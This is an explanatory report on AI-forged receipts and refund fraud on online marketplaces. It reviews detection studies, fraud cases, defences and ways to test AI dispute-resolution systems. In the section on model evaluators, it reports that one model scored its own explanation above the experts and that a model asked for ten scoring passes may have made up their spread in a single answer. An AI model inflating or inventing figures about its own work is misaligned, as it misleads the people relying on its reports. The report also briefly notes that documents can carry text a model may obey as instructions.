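The GPT4o-Receipt collection, published in March 2026, has 300 photographs of real receipts and 935 generated ones. GPT-4o wrote the text of each generated receipt, with eight to ten items, a subtotal, tax and a total. OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-1 then turned the text into a photograph of a printed receipt.

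Five multimodal models rated each receipt's appearance from 1 to 5, checked its arithmetic and facts, and decided whether AI had generated it. Thirty people also rated about 100 receipts each, but only on appearance. The researchers counted a human rating of 3 or lower as a flag. The last column below applies the measured rates to a marketplace where 3 percent of receipts are forged.

| | Generated receipts flagged | Real receipts flagged | Share of flags that are right if 3% are forged |
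|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 52% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 17% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% | 17% |

The paper calls Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, but the identifier it lists is for Sonnet 4.6.

Zhang and colleagues rank Claude first by F1 score, on a collection in which three out of four receipts are fake. On a marketplace with few forgeries, Gemini's flags would be right more often than Claude's, although Gemini would miss about seven times as many forgeries. Grok flagged nine out of ten real receipts as fake and still had a higher F1 score than people, so F1 is a poor guide here.

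The two best models, Claude and Gemini, reported wrong sums more often than any other error. Claude reported that the items didn't add up to the subtotal on 97.2 percent of the generated receipts, and Gemini on 85.9 percent. Claude reported tax errors on 75.9 percent and Gemini on 78.2 percent. Claude also flagged the address or shop details on 59.5 percent, and some receipts did have placeholder addresses such as "Anytown, USA". The test may have caused some of the tax errors, because the prompt set a rate of 8.25 percent and the collection includes shops in Britain and Australia.

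### Did people see the fakes better?

The paper mainly found that people were better than the models at seeing visual flaws but worse at classifying the receipts. On average, people rated real receipts 1.87 points higher than generated ones, compared with a gap of 1.38 points for Claude and 1.24 for Gemini. Yet both models caught more fakes than people did and raised fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to wrong sums in the fakes, which people don't notice if they look only at appearance. For example, a receipt still looks normal if its items come to $24.74 and its subtotal is $24.99.

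That may well be true, but the claim that people saw the flaws better is doubtful. A large average gap doesn't separate two groups well if the ratings are widely scattered, so it makes sense to divide the gap by the typical standard deviation:

people: 1.87 / 1.04 = 1.8

Claude: 1.38 / 0.46 = 3.0

The 0.46 is an estimate from the published confidence interval, assuming Claude's ratings varied as much for real receipts as for generated ones. Without that assumption, Claude's result would still be at least 2.1. By this measure, Claude's appearance ratings separated real receipts from generated ones better than people's did.

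It's also unclear how much the sums mattered. Claude flagged 97.2 percent of the generated receipts, reported wrong sums on 97.2 percent, and rated the appearance of 97.2 percent at 3 or lower. It gave all these answers in one response, so it may have decided that a receipt was fake and then marked it down on everything. Zhang and colleagues write that the reported errors match actual errors, but they list the lack of independently verified arithmetic as a limitation. They don't report how often the models found wrong sums on real receipts. An ordinary program could add up the items on all 1,235 receipts and show which sums are wrong.

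The comparison put people at a disadvantage because they typically spent 14 seconds on a receipt and never had to decide whether it was fake. If the researchers had also counted ratings of 4 as flags, people would have caught 93 percent of the fakes but also flagged 31 percent of the real receipts.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how well the models would detect fakes if forgers got the sums right. They counted a detection only if the model had also rated the receipt's appearance at 2 or lower or found a factual error. The resulting F1 scores imply that Claude would still catch about 86 percent of the fakes, Gemini about 73 percent and GPT-5 Nano about 35 percent. However, the estimate reuses the models' original answers, and a model that has found a wrong sum may be more likely to flag the address too. Testing the models on receipts with correct sums would be more convincing.

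### One changed number

A forger can also alter a genuine receipt. Wu and colleagues used AI to change one field on each of 4,061 real receipts and forms, typically altering less than 1 percent of the image. They then tested three systems on 812 of the forgeries and their 812 originals. GPT-4o rated a random forgery as more likely to be fake than a random original 50.9 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. On the same measure, TruFor, a general forgery detector, scored 75 percent. DocTamper, a detector trained on conventionally edited documents, scored 56 percent, compared with 98 percent on its own test set.

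A consistency check could expose only some of these forgeries. Many changed a phone number or street number, which nothing else on the receipt would contradict. One changed a shop's return period from seven days to five, which could decide a dispute over a late return. But about a quarter of the source documents were Indonesian receipts on which the researchers mostly changed prices and totals, so adding up the items might have revealed the change. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether any number had been digitally altered, but didn't tell it to check the sums. The result therefore mainly shows how well GPT-4o can detect forgeries by their appearance. The version tested dates from November 2024.

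### Do newer image generators make the same mistakes?

Nobody seems to have counted the wrong sums on receipts from newer generators, but these have clearly become better at drawing text. In February 2026, Wu and colleagues decided not to make their forgeries with GPT-Image-1 because its digits were often blurry or the wrong size. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a later test with more than 3,000 documents forged by its successor, GPT-Image-2. People identified the fakes 50.1 percent of the time, and TruFor's score fell to 60 percent. GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85 percent of its own forgeries as genuine.

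Receipts that GPT-Image-2 generates from scratch still seem easier to catch than those forgeries, which targeted particular fields such as totals and dates. In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 1,095 generated receipts and 986 real ones. It flagged 84.7 percent of the generated receipts and 3.7 percent of the real ones as fake. The paper doesn't report which clues the model used. The real receipts came from a 2019 collection of scans, so Qwen may have partly relied on the style of that collection.

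Zhang and colleagues attribute the wrong sums to the image generator, which they think treats digits as shapes rather than quantities. But GPT-4o wrote the text first, and could have got the totals wrong before there was any image. If so, the errors would persist until the language model improved, because a better image generator would only copy them more accurately. The researchers saved the text files, so they could check whether the totals were already wrong there.

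A forger can also correct the sums before submitting a receipt, so a correct total is weak evidence that the receipt is genuine. A wrong total is still a good reason to look more closely.

### Screenshots, invoices and delivery records

Merchants report receiving forged chats, but no public test seems to measure how well models recognise a forged conversation between a buyer and a seller. The closest test is *SynCred-Bench* (2026), which has 600 AI-generated images containing false claims, in formats that include invoices and chat records. Both multimodal models and specialised detectors were unreliable on it. The images show public misinformation, so background knowledge can help a model more than it would with a private chat.

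Results on other screenshots are mixed. In Wang and colleagues' *TextRich* test, Qwen flagged 61 percent of generated app screenshots and 0.5 percent of real ones. On tables, it flagged a higher share of real images (11 percent) than generated ones (7 percent). Invoices and delivery logs are mostly tables, so it may do poorly on them too, although the test didn't include either.

*So-Fake* (2025) gives an example of an altered screenshot of a social media post by Mark Zuckerberg. A model found no visible seams or inconsistent fonts and classified it as real. A separate detector then found a suspicious region, and the combined system correctly classified the screenshot as altered.

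Specialised detectors often fail on documents too. Fu and colleagues tested nine existing detectors on an equal mix of real documents and documents generated by GPT-Image-2. Eight were between 47 and 51 percent accurate, and the ninth reached 74 percent. None of the nine exceeded 51 percent on documents that were digital from the start and had been edited by Google's Nano Banana 2. The researchers' own detector, trained on documents, scored 84 percent on the GPT-Image-2 fakes but 50 percent on these edits.

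A better detector may be possible, since *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 96 percent accuracy on a set of GPT-Image-2 pictures. But detectors can fail on compressed images. The best specialised detector in the *TextRich* test caught 81 percent of the generated images, but almost none after JPEG compression at a quality setting of 65.

Text in a submitted document can also cause a different problem, because a model may read it as an instruction instead of as evidence.

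### Checking the document against a record

People can miss inconsistencies even in types of document they know well. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents change the names, addresses and account numbers on genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms. Three people who had reviewed loan applications before each received a set of the forgeries, without being told that the documents had been altered.

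Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements, or 10.6 percent, cited a real sign of forgery. All 14 involved identifiers that didn't match, such as two different account numbers in one statement. The forgeries contained known mismatches in 101 of the 132 files, so the reviewers missed most of them. The reviewers also complained about odd backgrounds and cropped transactions, but the genuine statements had the same layout.

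*Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that write forgery checks as computer code. Such a check could compare every account number in seconds, and a marketplace could run it on every document instead of relying on a model to detect the mismatch each time.

The loan study is tiny, and because it included no genuine files, it can't show how often such checks would wrongly flag honest applicants. Its authors work for Scam.ai, which develops fraud detection products. Ren also co-wrote GPT4o-Receipt and AIForge-Doc, so people with a commercial interest in the problem produced much of the evidence on forged documents.

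Ren and colleagues also point out that a document can be entirely consistent even if its supposed issuer didn't produce it. Suppose a buyer claims to have returned a $240 camera lens, but the seller says it never arrived. The buyer uploads a photograph of the carrier's drop-off receipt. The logo and the creased paper look right. Postage of $11.40 and insurance of $2.60 add up to the printed total of $14.00. The date is two days after the seller approved the return, and the tracking number has the right number of digits.

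The receipt passes the appearance and consistency checks. The platform then looks up the tracking number and finds that it belongs to a parcel delivered to another city a week before the date on the receipt. A model without access to the carrier's data could easily have ordered a $240 refund.

If the carrier had no entry for that number, the evidence against the buyer would be much weaker, because an employee might have forgotten to scan the parcel or the buyer might have mistyped the number. The platform should ask the carrier before treating the receipt as a forgery. A matching record wouldn't prove that the buyer returned the lens, since a genuine receipt for an empty box would pass all three checks.

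## What happens when fabricated evidence reaches a real platform?

On some Chinese marketplaces, a buyer can get a refund with a fabricated photograph without anyone judging whether it is real. The marketplaces may approve small claims automatically, and a seller who objects can spend more proving the fraud than the goods are worth. In the best-documented case, the fraudster placed more than a hundred orders before a platform went to the police.

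### How a refund-only claim gets paid

In a refund-only claim, a buyer asks for their money back without returning the goods. This makes sense for a box of bruised cherries, which may cost more to send back than it's worth. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* compares the policies of 14 platforms, including Amazon, eBay and Walmart, and all of them allow such refunds in some cases.

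For the same study, researchers interviewed 17 people who had handled complaints for online shops in China and 13 who had worked for the platforms, with one person in both groups. One after-sales worker on Taobao said that refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan, or about $3, are basically approved directly, and that the platform bears the loss itself. A worker at Dewu, which sells trainers and other fashion, thought software generally shouldn't handle refund-only claims alone.

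The same Dewu worker said that staff approve a claim by default if they can't find a problem with the evidence. In effect, the seller has to prove that the picture is fake. A worker at Meituan, a delivery platform, described automatic refunds after just two pictures. Some platforms also monitor the chat between buyer and seller, and certain keywords can trigger an automatic payment. A seller of make-up brushes said this sometimes happened after a single exchange, before the shop knew about it.

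One Pinduoduo worker said that the chatbot can't recognise generated images and might treat one as a quality fault. This may be because the chatbot never examines the picture and would accept a photograph of anything, rather than because a fake fooled a multimodal model. The Taobao worker said that the platform's AI agents work from text templates and can't analyse pictures, and a menswear seller said that the system approves refunds based on simple descriptions. The study doesn't identify the software, so it is better evidence about how platforms process claims than about what a current model would do with the same photograph.

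Human review doesn't necessarily stop a fake either. A Pinduoduo worker could declare evidence invalid only if a supervisor agreed. Another worker would lose a bonus for slow replies, and the Taobao worker said nobody is rewarded for stopping fraud. These conditions make it easier to approve a doubtful claim than to investigate it.

Sellers who appeal need stronger evidence than the buyers did. A toy seller said that a successful appeal requires complete records, including surveillance footage of the shipment. The seller once recovered 50 yuan, but only after the media took an interest. The menswear seller said that once the platform has paid the buyer and closed the case, it's very hard to get the money back, even if the returned item turns out to have problems.

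### Does anyone know how common this is?

The interviews can't show what share of refund claims contain fabricated evidence. The researchers deliberately recruited people who had dealt with refund fraud, so the share of merchants who complained about the cost of providing evidence (12 of 17) is a poor guide to other shops.

The participants' impressions could also be wrong in either direction. A seller may mistake a convincing fake for an honest complaint, or a genuine but odd-looking photograph for fraud. The researchers didn't interview any buyers, who might have described the same platforms as biased towards sellers. The paper also cites an international survey in which 57 percent of merchants reported a rise in refund and policy abuse, but such abuse includes much more than AI-generated pictures.

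Interviews are more useful for learning how fraud gets through than how often it does. Several people on different platforms independently described quick approvals and difficult appeals, and they are unlikely to have all imagined them. To measure frequency, a marketplace could request the goods back in a random sample of refund-only claims, at its own expense, and check for the claimed damage. Some buyers would already have thrown the goods away, but the result would still be much more informative than sellers' suspicions.

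### Four cases

The clearest case comes from Hengshan County in Hunan, China. 央视新闻's *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, describes a man who ordered durians and cherries, used AI to make them look rotten in photographs, claimed refunds, and then sold the fruit cheaply. Over four months he placed more than 100 orders and obtained 60 durians and five boxes of cherries, together worth just over 16,000 yuan. Police found 75 phones he had used in the fraud. A court sentenced him to a year in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan. A judge said the sentence would have been six to nine months if the man had not had a fraud conviction from 2024.

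The fruit was worth about 250 yuan an item, far above the 20-yuan level the Taobao worker described, so automatic approval of small claims can't explain this case unless the platforms involved had a much higher limit. A platform reported the man to the police after noticing that he frequently bought expensive fruit and claimed it was rotten. The police then traced his internet connections and cross-checked the records. An adjudicator with only one of his claims would have seen a photograph of a bad durian, but not the pattern of repeated claims.

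Taho Avenue, a café in Dubai, received a refund complaint with a photograph of spilled drinks in October 2026. According to *Dubai Café Exposes AI-Generated Photo Used in Fraudulent Food Delivery Refund Claim* (Husain, 2026), the customer had ordered boba, which are chewy tapioca balls, but the picture seemed to show sago, a different starch. The cups, the lids and the writing on the sleeves were also wrong. The café seals its cups with tape, which made the spill suspicious too. This is the café's own account, from an Instagram post that it later deleted, but the mismatches are specific. A model with photographs of the café's real packaging could probably have found some of them, though a customer who edited a photograph of the actual drinks would have avoided most of them.

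A seller who spots a fake may still lose the dispute. 肖 (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, describes a Chinese clothes seller who agreed to refund a buyer for a garment that didn't fit, provided the buyer cut it up. The buyer's photograph showed a suspiciously neat zigzag cut, and the garment's bow and pattern had disappeared. An AI tool also flagged the picture as a possible composite. When the seller listed the problems, the buyer dropped the request, but applied again the next day and asked the platform to intervene. The seller refused, but the platform paid the buyer anyway.

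Sellers can fabricate evidence too. *How Can You Tell if an Airbnb Host Used AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a guest whose host tried to charge $1,200 for a flooded toilet. The guest accused the host of generating the picture with AI, and said they hadn't used toilet paper. In an earlier case, which the Guardian reported in August 2025, a London academic left a Manhattan apartment early because she felt unsafe, then had to fight a damage claim that she said relied on manipulated photographs. These guests have the same problem as the fruit sellers, because they can't go back to photograph the room. A platform that checks only the customer's pictures would miss this kind of fraud.

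### Why sellers often give up

A fruit seller in the interview study makes about 1 yuan of profit per order. Suppose a box of oranges sells for 30 yuan, and the fruit, packing and postage cost 29. If a buyer gets a full refund through a false claim, the seller loses 29 yuan and needs 29 honest sales to make it up.

Now suppose an appeal takes 40 minutes of work by someone who earns 30 yuan an hour, and that one appeal in four succeeds:

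cost of appealing = 40/60 × 30 = 20 yuan

expected recovery = 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 yuan

The average appeal would lose the seller another 12.5 yuan. Appealing would be worthwhile only for orders above 80 yuan (20 / 0.25), or if more than two-thirds of appeals succeeded. The wage, time and success rate are invented, but sellers of any cheap product would still lose money by appealing if an appeal takes more than a few minutes to prepare.

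The buyer can make the fake in a minute. If half of these claims succeed, the buyer gains 15 yuan per attempt on average. A failed attempt costs very little, because the buyer keeps the oranges and has paid the normal price. The buyer can also reuse the fake, and the fruit seller found that one person had sent the same manipulated photograph to four shops.

A dispute can harm a seller's business as well as take up staff time. Several merchants said they pay the refund because a bad review would hurt them more. In another of 肖's examples, a buyer sent a porcelain seller a fake photograph of broken goods, then made threats after realising that the trick had failed. The seller asked the courier to help record packing videos, consulted the police and repeatedly contacted the platform, and the shop added no new products for several days.

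An investigation is easier to justify for the platform than for a single seller. Suppose it costs 500 yuan to compare a buyer's claims, addresses and devices. No seller would spend that over a single durian, but it's small compared with the 16,000 yuan lost in Hengshan. The platform can also see all the claims, whereas each seller sees only its own. These are good reasons to make the platform responsible for finding repeated fraud, even if its rules make the seller prove that a particular photograph is fake.

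### What would each defence catch?

A buyer can support a false claim without using AI. Participants in the interview study described buyers who tore clothes, broke mirrors or returned counterfeits. Suppose a shop sends an undamaged ceramic bowl. The buyer could edit a crack into a photograph of it, break it deliberately, or keep it and present someone else's broken bowl. The table shows which of these tricks each defence could expose.

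| Defence | Edited photograph | Deliberate damage | Substituted bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from several angles | Often | No | Only if the original has distinctive marks |
| Photograph taken inside the app | Yes, unless the buyer defeats the camera check | No | No |
| Signed image provenance | Yes, if the camera signs its pictures | No | No |
| Return of the goods | Yes | Rarely | Only if the seller can identify the original |
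| Physical code on the bowl | No | No | Yes, if the buyer can't move or copy it |
| Search for reused images | Only if the picture appeared before | Only if the picture appeared before | Only if the picture appeared before |
| Account history | Only with repeated claims | Only with repeated claims | Only with repeated claims |

Even a perfect detector of edited images would leave most of the second and third columns unchanged. It might also lead some fraudsters to break the goods, although that is less attractive if they want to keep or resell them.

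#### Better pictures

A video from several angles is harder to fake than a photograph, because a crack in the product has to stay in the same place as the camera moves. A Dewu worker said that people who submit fabricated pictures usually can't produce more pictures and videos. That may change, since the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used for E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2025), a machine-written summary of a news story, already mentions fake videos of damaged goods.

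A live call is stronger evidence, since the adjudicator can ask the buyer to turn the bowl over or hold a coin next to the crack. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, suggests that insurers use live inspections and photographs that include an object of known size. However, a call takes up both the buyer's and the adjudicator's time, which is hard to justify over a 30-yuan box of oranges.

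Sellers can film goods before sending them, but the video proves only what condition the goods were in at that time. A citrus seller in Zhejiang province records every package and still faced several suspected AI refund scams over three months, China Daily (2025) reported. A video of fresh oranges leaving the shop can't rule out that they went mouldy on the way.

If the buyer has to take the photograph inside the marketplace's app, they can't upload an edited file from their phone's gallery. The app can also record the time and ask for a particular angle. This is a small burden for someone who still has the goods and a working camera. A fraudster can still display an edited picture on a screen and photograph that. The interview study also cites research on tools that hijack a phone's camera or feed false video into an app.

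Signed provenance links a picture to the camera that took it. The camera adds a cryptographic signature, which lets software detect later changes to the file. Ordinary metadata has no such protection, so a fraudster can rewrite the date or the camera name. The signature doesn't prove that the scene was real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen.

Platforms often compress pictures on upload, as a lawyer 肖 interviewed points out, so a marketplace would have to check pictures for a signature before compressing them. Many phones and cameras don't sign pictures, so treating unsigned pictures as suspicious would mainly penalise people for the device they own.

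#### Checking the goods

Returning the bowl is the most direct way to check whether it's cracked. Merchants in the interview study offer returns to screen out fraud, because in their experience fraudsters want the money without giving up the goods. This screening is imperfect because an honest buyer may refuse to repack a leaking bottle or queue at a post office over a $3 item, and some goods, such as rotten durians, can't usefully be returned.

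Requiring a return doesn't prevent fraud if the platform refunds the buyer too early. According to the make-up brush seller, some buyers start a return, receive the refund, and then ask the courier to redirect the parcel back to them. The platform could delay the refund until the seller has inspected the goods, but an honest buyer would have neither the money nor a working product in the meantime, and a dishonest seller could claim the parcel was empty.

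The returned item may also be the wrong one. In August 2026, an American court sentenced two people for leading a scheme that returned thousands of counterfeit iPhones and other devices to Apple. According to the IRS's *Two Chinese nationals sentenced to federal prison* (2026), Apple lost at least $16.2 million. Apple could inspect the devices themselves, which gave it much more evidence than a model has when it judges a photograph.

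A physical code can help identify the item. The interview study recommends packing items with tamper-evident marks, such as random patterns, and a shipment-specific QR code, which it argues would be hard to simulate without prior knowledge. This should stop someone from using a stranger's photograph, but the actual buyer can photograph the bowl with its code and edit a crack into the image. The code would show which bowl is in the picture, but not whether the damage is real. It also adds work for the seller, and may be useless if it's on a box that the buyer has thrown away.

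#### Looking beyond the single claim

Searching for reused images requires almost no effort from honest buyers. If the same photo of a cracked bowl appeared in another person's claim last month, that is strong evidence against the new claim, though the platform should first check that the earlier claimant didn't copy the photo from the new one. Finding no match is weak evidence that a photo is genuine, because an image generator can make a new picture every time.

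The search works better if platforms share data, since someone could send the same photograph to shops on several platforms. Ten of the 29 participants in the interview study thought privacy rules hindered this. The researchers suggest sharing fingerprints, short codes calculated from the photographs, instead of the photographs themselves. A match wouldn't prove fraud, because a buyer might honestly send the same photograph to the shop, the courier and the bank.

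Account history can expose all three tricks, as it did in the eBay dispute over the empty BlackBerry box. But it helps little against a first offence, and fraudsters can switch accounts. The Hengshan man may have used his 75 phones for this, although the court report doesn't say so. Fraudsters can also build up a good record first. A merchant in the interview study said that normal accounts get direct approval for their first few refund requests, which would make a new or carefully maintained account valuable to fraudsters.

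A good history can also lead a model to favor the wrong party. If a model learns that sellers with thousands of sales usually win, it may ignore clear evidence that a bowl is defective. The menswear seller argued that a platform shouldn't use a customer's credit record to judge the quality of returned goods. That goes a little too far, because repeated similar claims from one buyer are relevant, but buying a lot or often returning clothes that fit badly doesn't show whether the bowl is cracked.

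### What about honest buyers?

Most of these defences require the buyer to do something extra, and some honest buyers can't. An unboxing video is the hardest to provide, because the buyer has to start filming before knowing that anything is wrong. One merchant said customers mostly decline to provide one. Other buyers may have already cleaned up the spilled drink, or have a broken phone camera.

Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 claims, of which 30 are fabricated, and refuses any without a video. If 25 of the fraudsters and 10 percent of the 970 honest buyers can't produce one, the rule stops 25 fraudulent refunds and 97 legitimate ones. It would be fairer to let buyers choose between a video, a live call and a free return, and to treat a missing video as missing evidence instead of as a sign of fraud. The amount of evidence required should also depend on the value of the claim.

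Honest buyers can also lose because their complaints sound unlikely. The toy seller rejects claims if the damage looks too severe for normal use. The South China Morning Post quotes an electric toothbrush seller who received a photograph of a rusty brush and complained of claims that defy common sense. Both sellers may have been right, but unusual defects do occur, and these are the defects a seller or a model is least likely to have seen.

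At Currys, a British electronics retailer, customers reported receiving dummy phones, bags of rice and a used laptop, and then had trouble getting refunds. According to Tech Times UK's *Woman Pays £750 for iPhone From Currys* (2026), one woman received the same fake iPhone three times. The complaints led to questions about how Currys checks returned electronics. If a shop accepts a fake phone as a return and sends it out again, the next customer's honest complaint will sound like a fraudulent one.

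An accusation can also pressure people to settle. A clothes seller in the interview study hints to the buyer that a picture may be fake, then offers some compensation once the buyer loses confidence. A fraudster benefits from this, while an honest buyer receives less than they are owed. Debevoise notes that insurers often pay the undisputed part of a claim when they can't prove fraud. In a refund dispute, this works if the parties agree that one of two bowls arrived broken. If they disagree about the only bowl, splitting the money guarantees that the honest party loses something.

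Defences against fraud can harm people who never made a claim. While the Hengshan man was active, several platforms marked the whole county as high-risk. A police officer said sellers refused to ship durians and cherries once they saw a Hengshan address, so residents couldn't buy them online.

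## How should a system be tested before it decides real disputes?

A marketplace should test a system on old disputes that several experts have decided independently, and then on altered copies of those disputes. If the results are good, the system can give verdicts on live disputes without anyone acting on them, and then decide a small share of real cases. Comparing the system only with past decisions would miss many failures, such as trusting a forged receipt that also fooled the staff.

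| Step | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare verdicts with expert answers | Misapplied rules, or weakness on one type of dispute |
| 2. Run the same cases again | Random flips |
| 3. Reorder or reword the statements, or change an irrelevant detail | Verdicts that depend on presentation |
| 4. Reverse a rule or remove the decisive evidence | Verdicts that ignore the rules or the evidence |
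| 5. Add fabricated evidence and genuine controls | Belief in fakes, or distrust of honest people |
| 6. Run silently beside staff | Test cases that don't resemble the real caseload |
| 7. Decide a few live cases | Problems that arise when people respond to the verdicts |
| 8. Retest after every change, and keep monitoring | Changes in behaviour over time |

Published standards support parts of this procedure. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of governments, advises testers to define exactly what they are measuring and to make the test resemble real use. It leaves out adversarial tests, so it offers little help with testing how a system handles forged evidence. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency, describes a four-stage method for organisations to build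 their own assessments.

The marketplace still has to choose a pass mark, and should do so before seeing any results. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on using models to screen research papers, recommends deciding in advance how much error is acceptable and what happens if the system exceeds that limit. Otherwise, a company that finds 4 percent of refusals were wrong can easily set the limit at 5 percent afterwards.

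### Choosing the disputes

A random sample contains few of the rarer disputes. If 2 percent of disputes are over more than $500, a sample of 600 will include about 12 of them. The marketplace could deliberately include 150 and then weight the results by each group's real share. If the system gets 3 percent of ordinary disputes and 20 percent of expensive ones wrong, its expected error rate in use is

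0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 20% = 3.3%

Without the weights, the test would give 7.3 percent. The same method works for types of complaint, such as missing parcels and damaged goods.

Sampling by difficulty is harder, because the tester has to find the difficult cases first. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, wrote 310 refund, warranty and similar requests under paraphrased policies from eBay, Airbnb and other organisations. They ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash four times on each request and kept the 65 that it approved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. In 34 further runs, only 24 of the 65 stayed in that range. Four runs were too few to identify borderline requests reliably, and a request that is borderline for one model may be easy for another. Disagreement between human experts is probably a better guide to difficulty.

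The test disputes should also be newer than any the developers used to write the prompt or gave the system as precedents. Du and colleagues split their seller appeals by date to achieve this, which is closer to real use than splitting them randomly. Keeping the test disputes private prevents a future model from learning the answers in training.

### Finding the right answers

At least three experts should decide each dispute from the file and the rules, without seeing the original decision, the model's verdict or one another's answers. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of whether models can find contradictions in contracts, used a procedure that a marketplace could copy. Three evaluators first assessed 100 practice items separately and discussed their differences. They then worked independently, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa.

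A dispute test needs borderline cases because flips are most common there. A marketplace therefore shouldn't copy the instruction to answer "no" when in doubt, which left those cases out to make the benchmark cleaner. Experts should be able to answer that the rules don't settle a dispute. In Yao and colleagues' study, three annotators judged 40 of the close calls, and in 35 the policy didn't directly decide the answer.

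The tester should keep each expert's answer as well as the majority's, and report the model's accuracy separately for unanimous and split cases. A model that disagrees with two of three experts may have applied a vague rule reasonably, whereas disagreeing with all three probably means it made a mistake.

A model should get separate scores for matching past decisions and for applying the rules correctly. If a marketplace's staff followed the rules in 170 of 200 disputes, a model that copied them perfectly would score 100 percent on past decisions and 85 percent on the rules. A model that applied the rules perfectly would score 85 percent on past decisions and 100 percent on the rules. If the marketplace looked only at past decisions, it would choose the model that repeats its staff's errors.

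Past human decisions also often determine whether anyone observes the true outcome, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls the selective labels problem. For example, nobody learns whether a defendant would have returned to court if a judge keeps them in jail. Similarly, if marketplace staff refuse a claim for a cracked bowl without asking for the bowl back, they never find out whether it was cracked. Inspections of returned goods are therefore good evidence only about the kinds of claims that staff take seriously enough to request a return.

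Appeal rates are also a poor measure of accuracy, because many people who lose small disputes don't think an appeal is worth the effort. For example, a system might wrong 80 people in $10 disputes and 20 in $500 disputes. If 5 percent of the first group and half of the second appeal, the marketplace receives 14 justified appeals. If a new version wrongs 160 people in $10 disputes and 10 in $500 disputes, and people appeal at the same rates, justified appeals fall to 13 even though wrong verdicts rise from 100 to 170.

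### Can other models supply the answers?

A study from Visa's research group suggests that a company can be misled if it saves money by using other models' answers as the reference instead of experts' answers. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models explained which kinds of merchant carry a high or low risk of fraud, returns and disputed payments. Each model then scored all five explanations, including its own, from 0 to 10. Twenty-six payment-industry experts scored the same explanations without knowing which model had written them.

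The models' scores were 0.46 points higher than the experts' on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanation 1.14 points above the experts' average. GPT-5.1 looked too harsh because it scored its own explanation 0.33 points below the other models' average, but its score was 0.01 points below the experts' average. A tester who used the other models as the standard would have raised GPT-5.1's score and moved it further from the experts' average.

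Hiding the models' names reduced the average gap only slightly, to 0.43 points, so the gap doesn't mainly come from recognising a name.

The study also reports how much each model's scores varied over ten runs, usually by much less than a point. These figures are less convincing because the prompt told the model to do all ten scoring passes itself and report their average and spread, so the model may have made up the spread in a single answer. A marketplace should run the model separately for each score and calculate the variation with ordinary software.

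The researchers also compared the models' risk ratings with four years of payment data. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings matched best, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means identical order. GPT-5.1 came fourth at 0.56, although the experts had ranked its explanation second, almost level with Claude's. Experts may reward good explanations even when the ratings are less accurate, but the evidence is weak because each correlation is based on only about 15 merchant categories. GPT-5.1's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

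Most disputes have no equivalent of the payment data. When one exists, such as a courier's weight record or an inspection of the returned goods, it should take priority over the experts' opinion about what happened. Wang and colleagues also recommend adjusting for each model's usual tendency. A marketplace could do this by using the expert-labelled cases to set how strong a buyer's claim must be for a refund.

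### Altered copies of the same dispute

Paired tests compare a model's verdicts on two versions of a case file that differ in one respect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted the idea from software testing and distinguished edits that should leave the answer the same from edits that should change it in a known way. The tester needs both kinds, because a model that always rules for the seller would pass every test in which the verdict should stay the same.

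For example, a buyer pays $180 for a used sewing machine listed as "fully working", but the seller wrote in the chat before the sale that the reverse stitch was broken. The file includes the platform's log of that chat, and both sides agree that the stitch is broken. The marketplace's rules give the chat more weight than the listing, so the seller should win. The table shows invented results for a model that judged each version of the case ten times.

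| Version of the file | Runs the seller should win | Runs the seller won |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 |
| Parties in the opposite order | 10 | 6 |
| Buyer's statement reworded | 10 | 9 |
| Buyer is a nurse instead of a student | 10 | 10 |
| Rule reversed, so the listing outweighs the chat | 0 | 8 |
| Seller's warning removed from the chat | 0 | 1 |
| Forged screenshot added, in which the seller says the stitch now works | 10 | 1 |
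| The same message added as a genuine one, and to the log | 0 | 0 |

The model changed its verdict when the tester removed the seller's warning, so it was using the evidence. It mostly kept its verdict when the tester changed the rule, which suggests that it gives chat messages more weight regardless of the rules. If the tester had not also changed the rule, the model would have seemed to be following the rules.

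It also accepted the forged screenshot as genuine in nine out of ten runs, although the log contained no such message. The control with a genuine screenshot is necessary because a model could reject the forgery by ignoring every screenshot a buyer sends. That model would rule for the seller in both of the last two rows, which would be wrong in the second, where the buyer is honest.

One dispute is too little evidence for some of these conclusions. The drop from nine seller wins to six when the order changed could easily be chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about 30 percent of the time if order had no effect. The tester should look for the same pattern across many disputes. For a full test, the tester should also use fakes from several image editors, because detection rates vary widely between them. The fakes and controls should be saved at the same size and quality.

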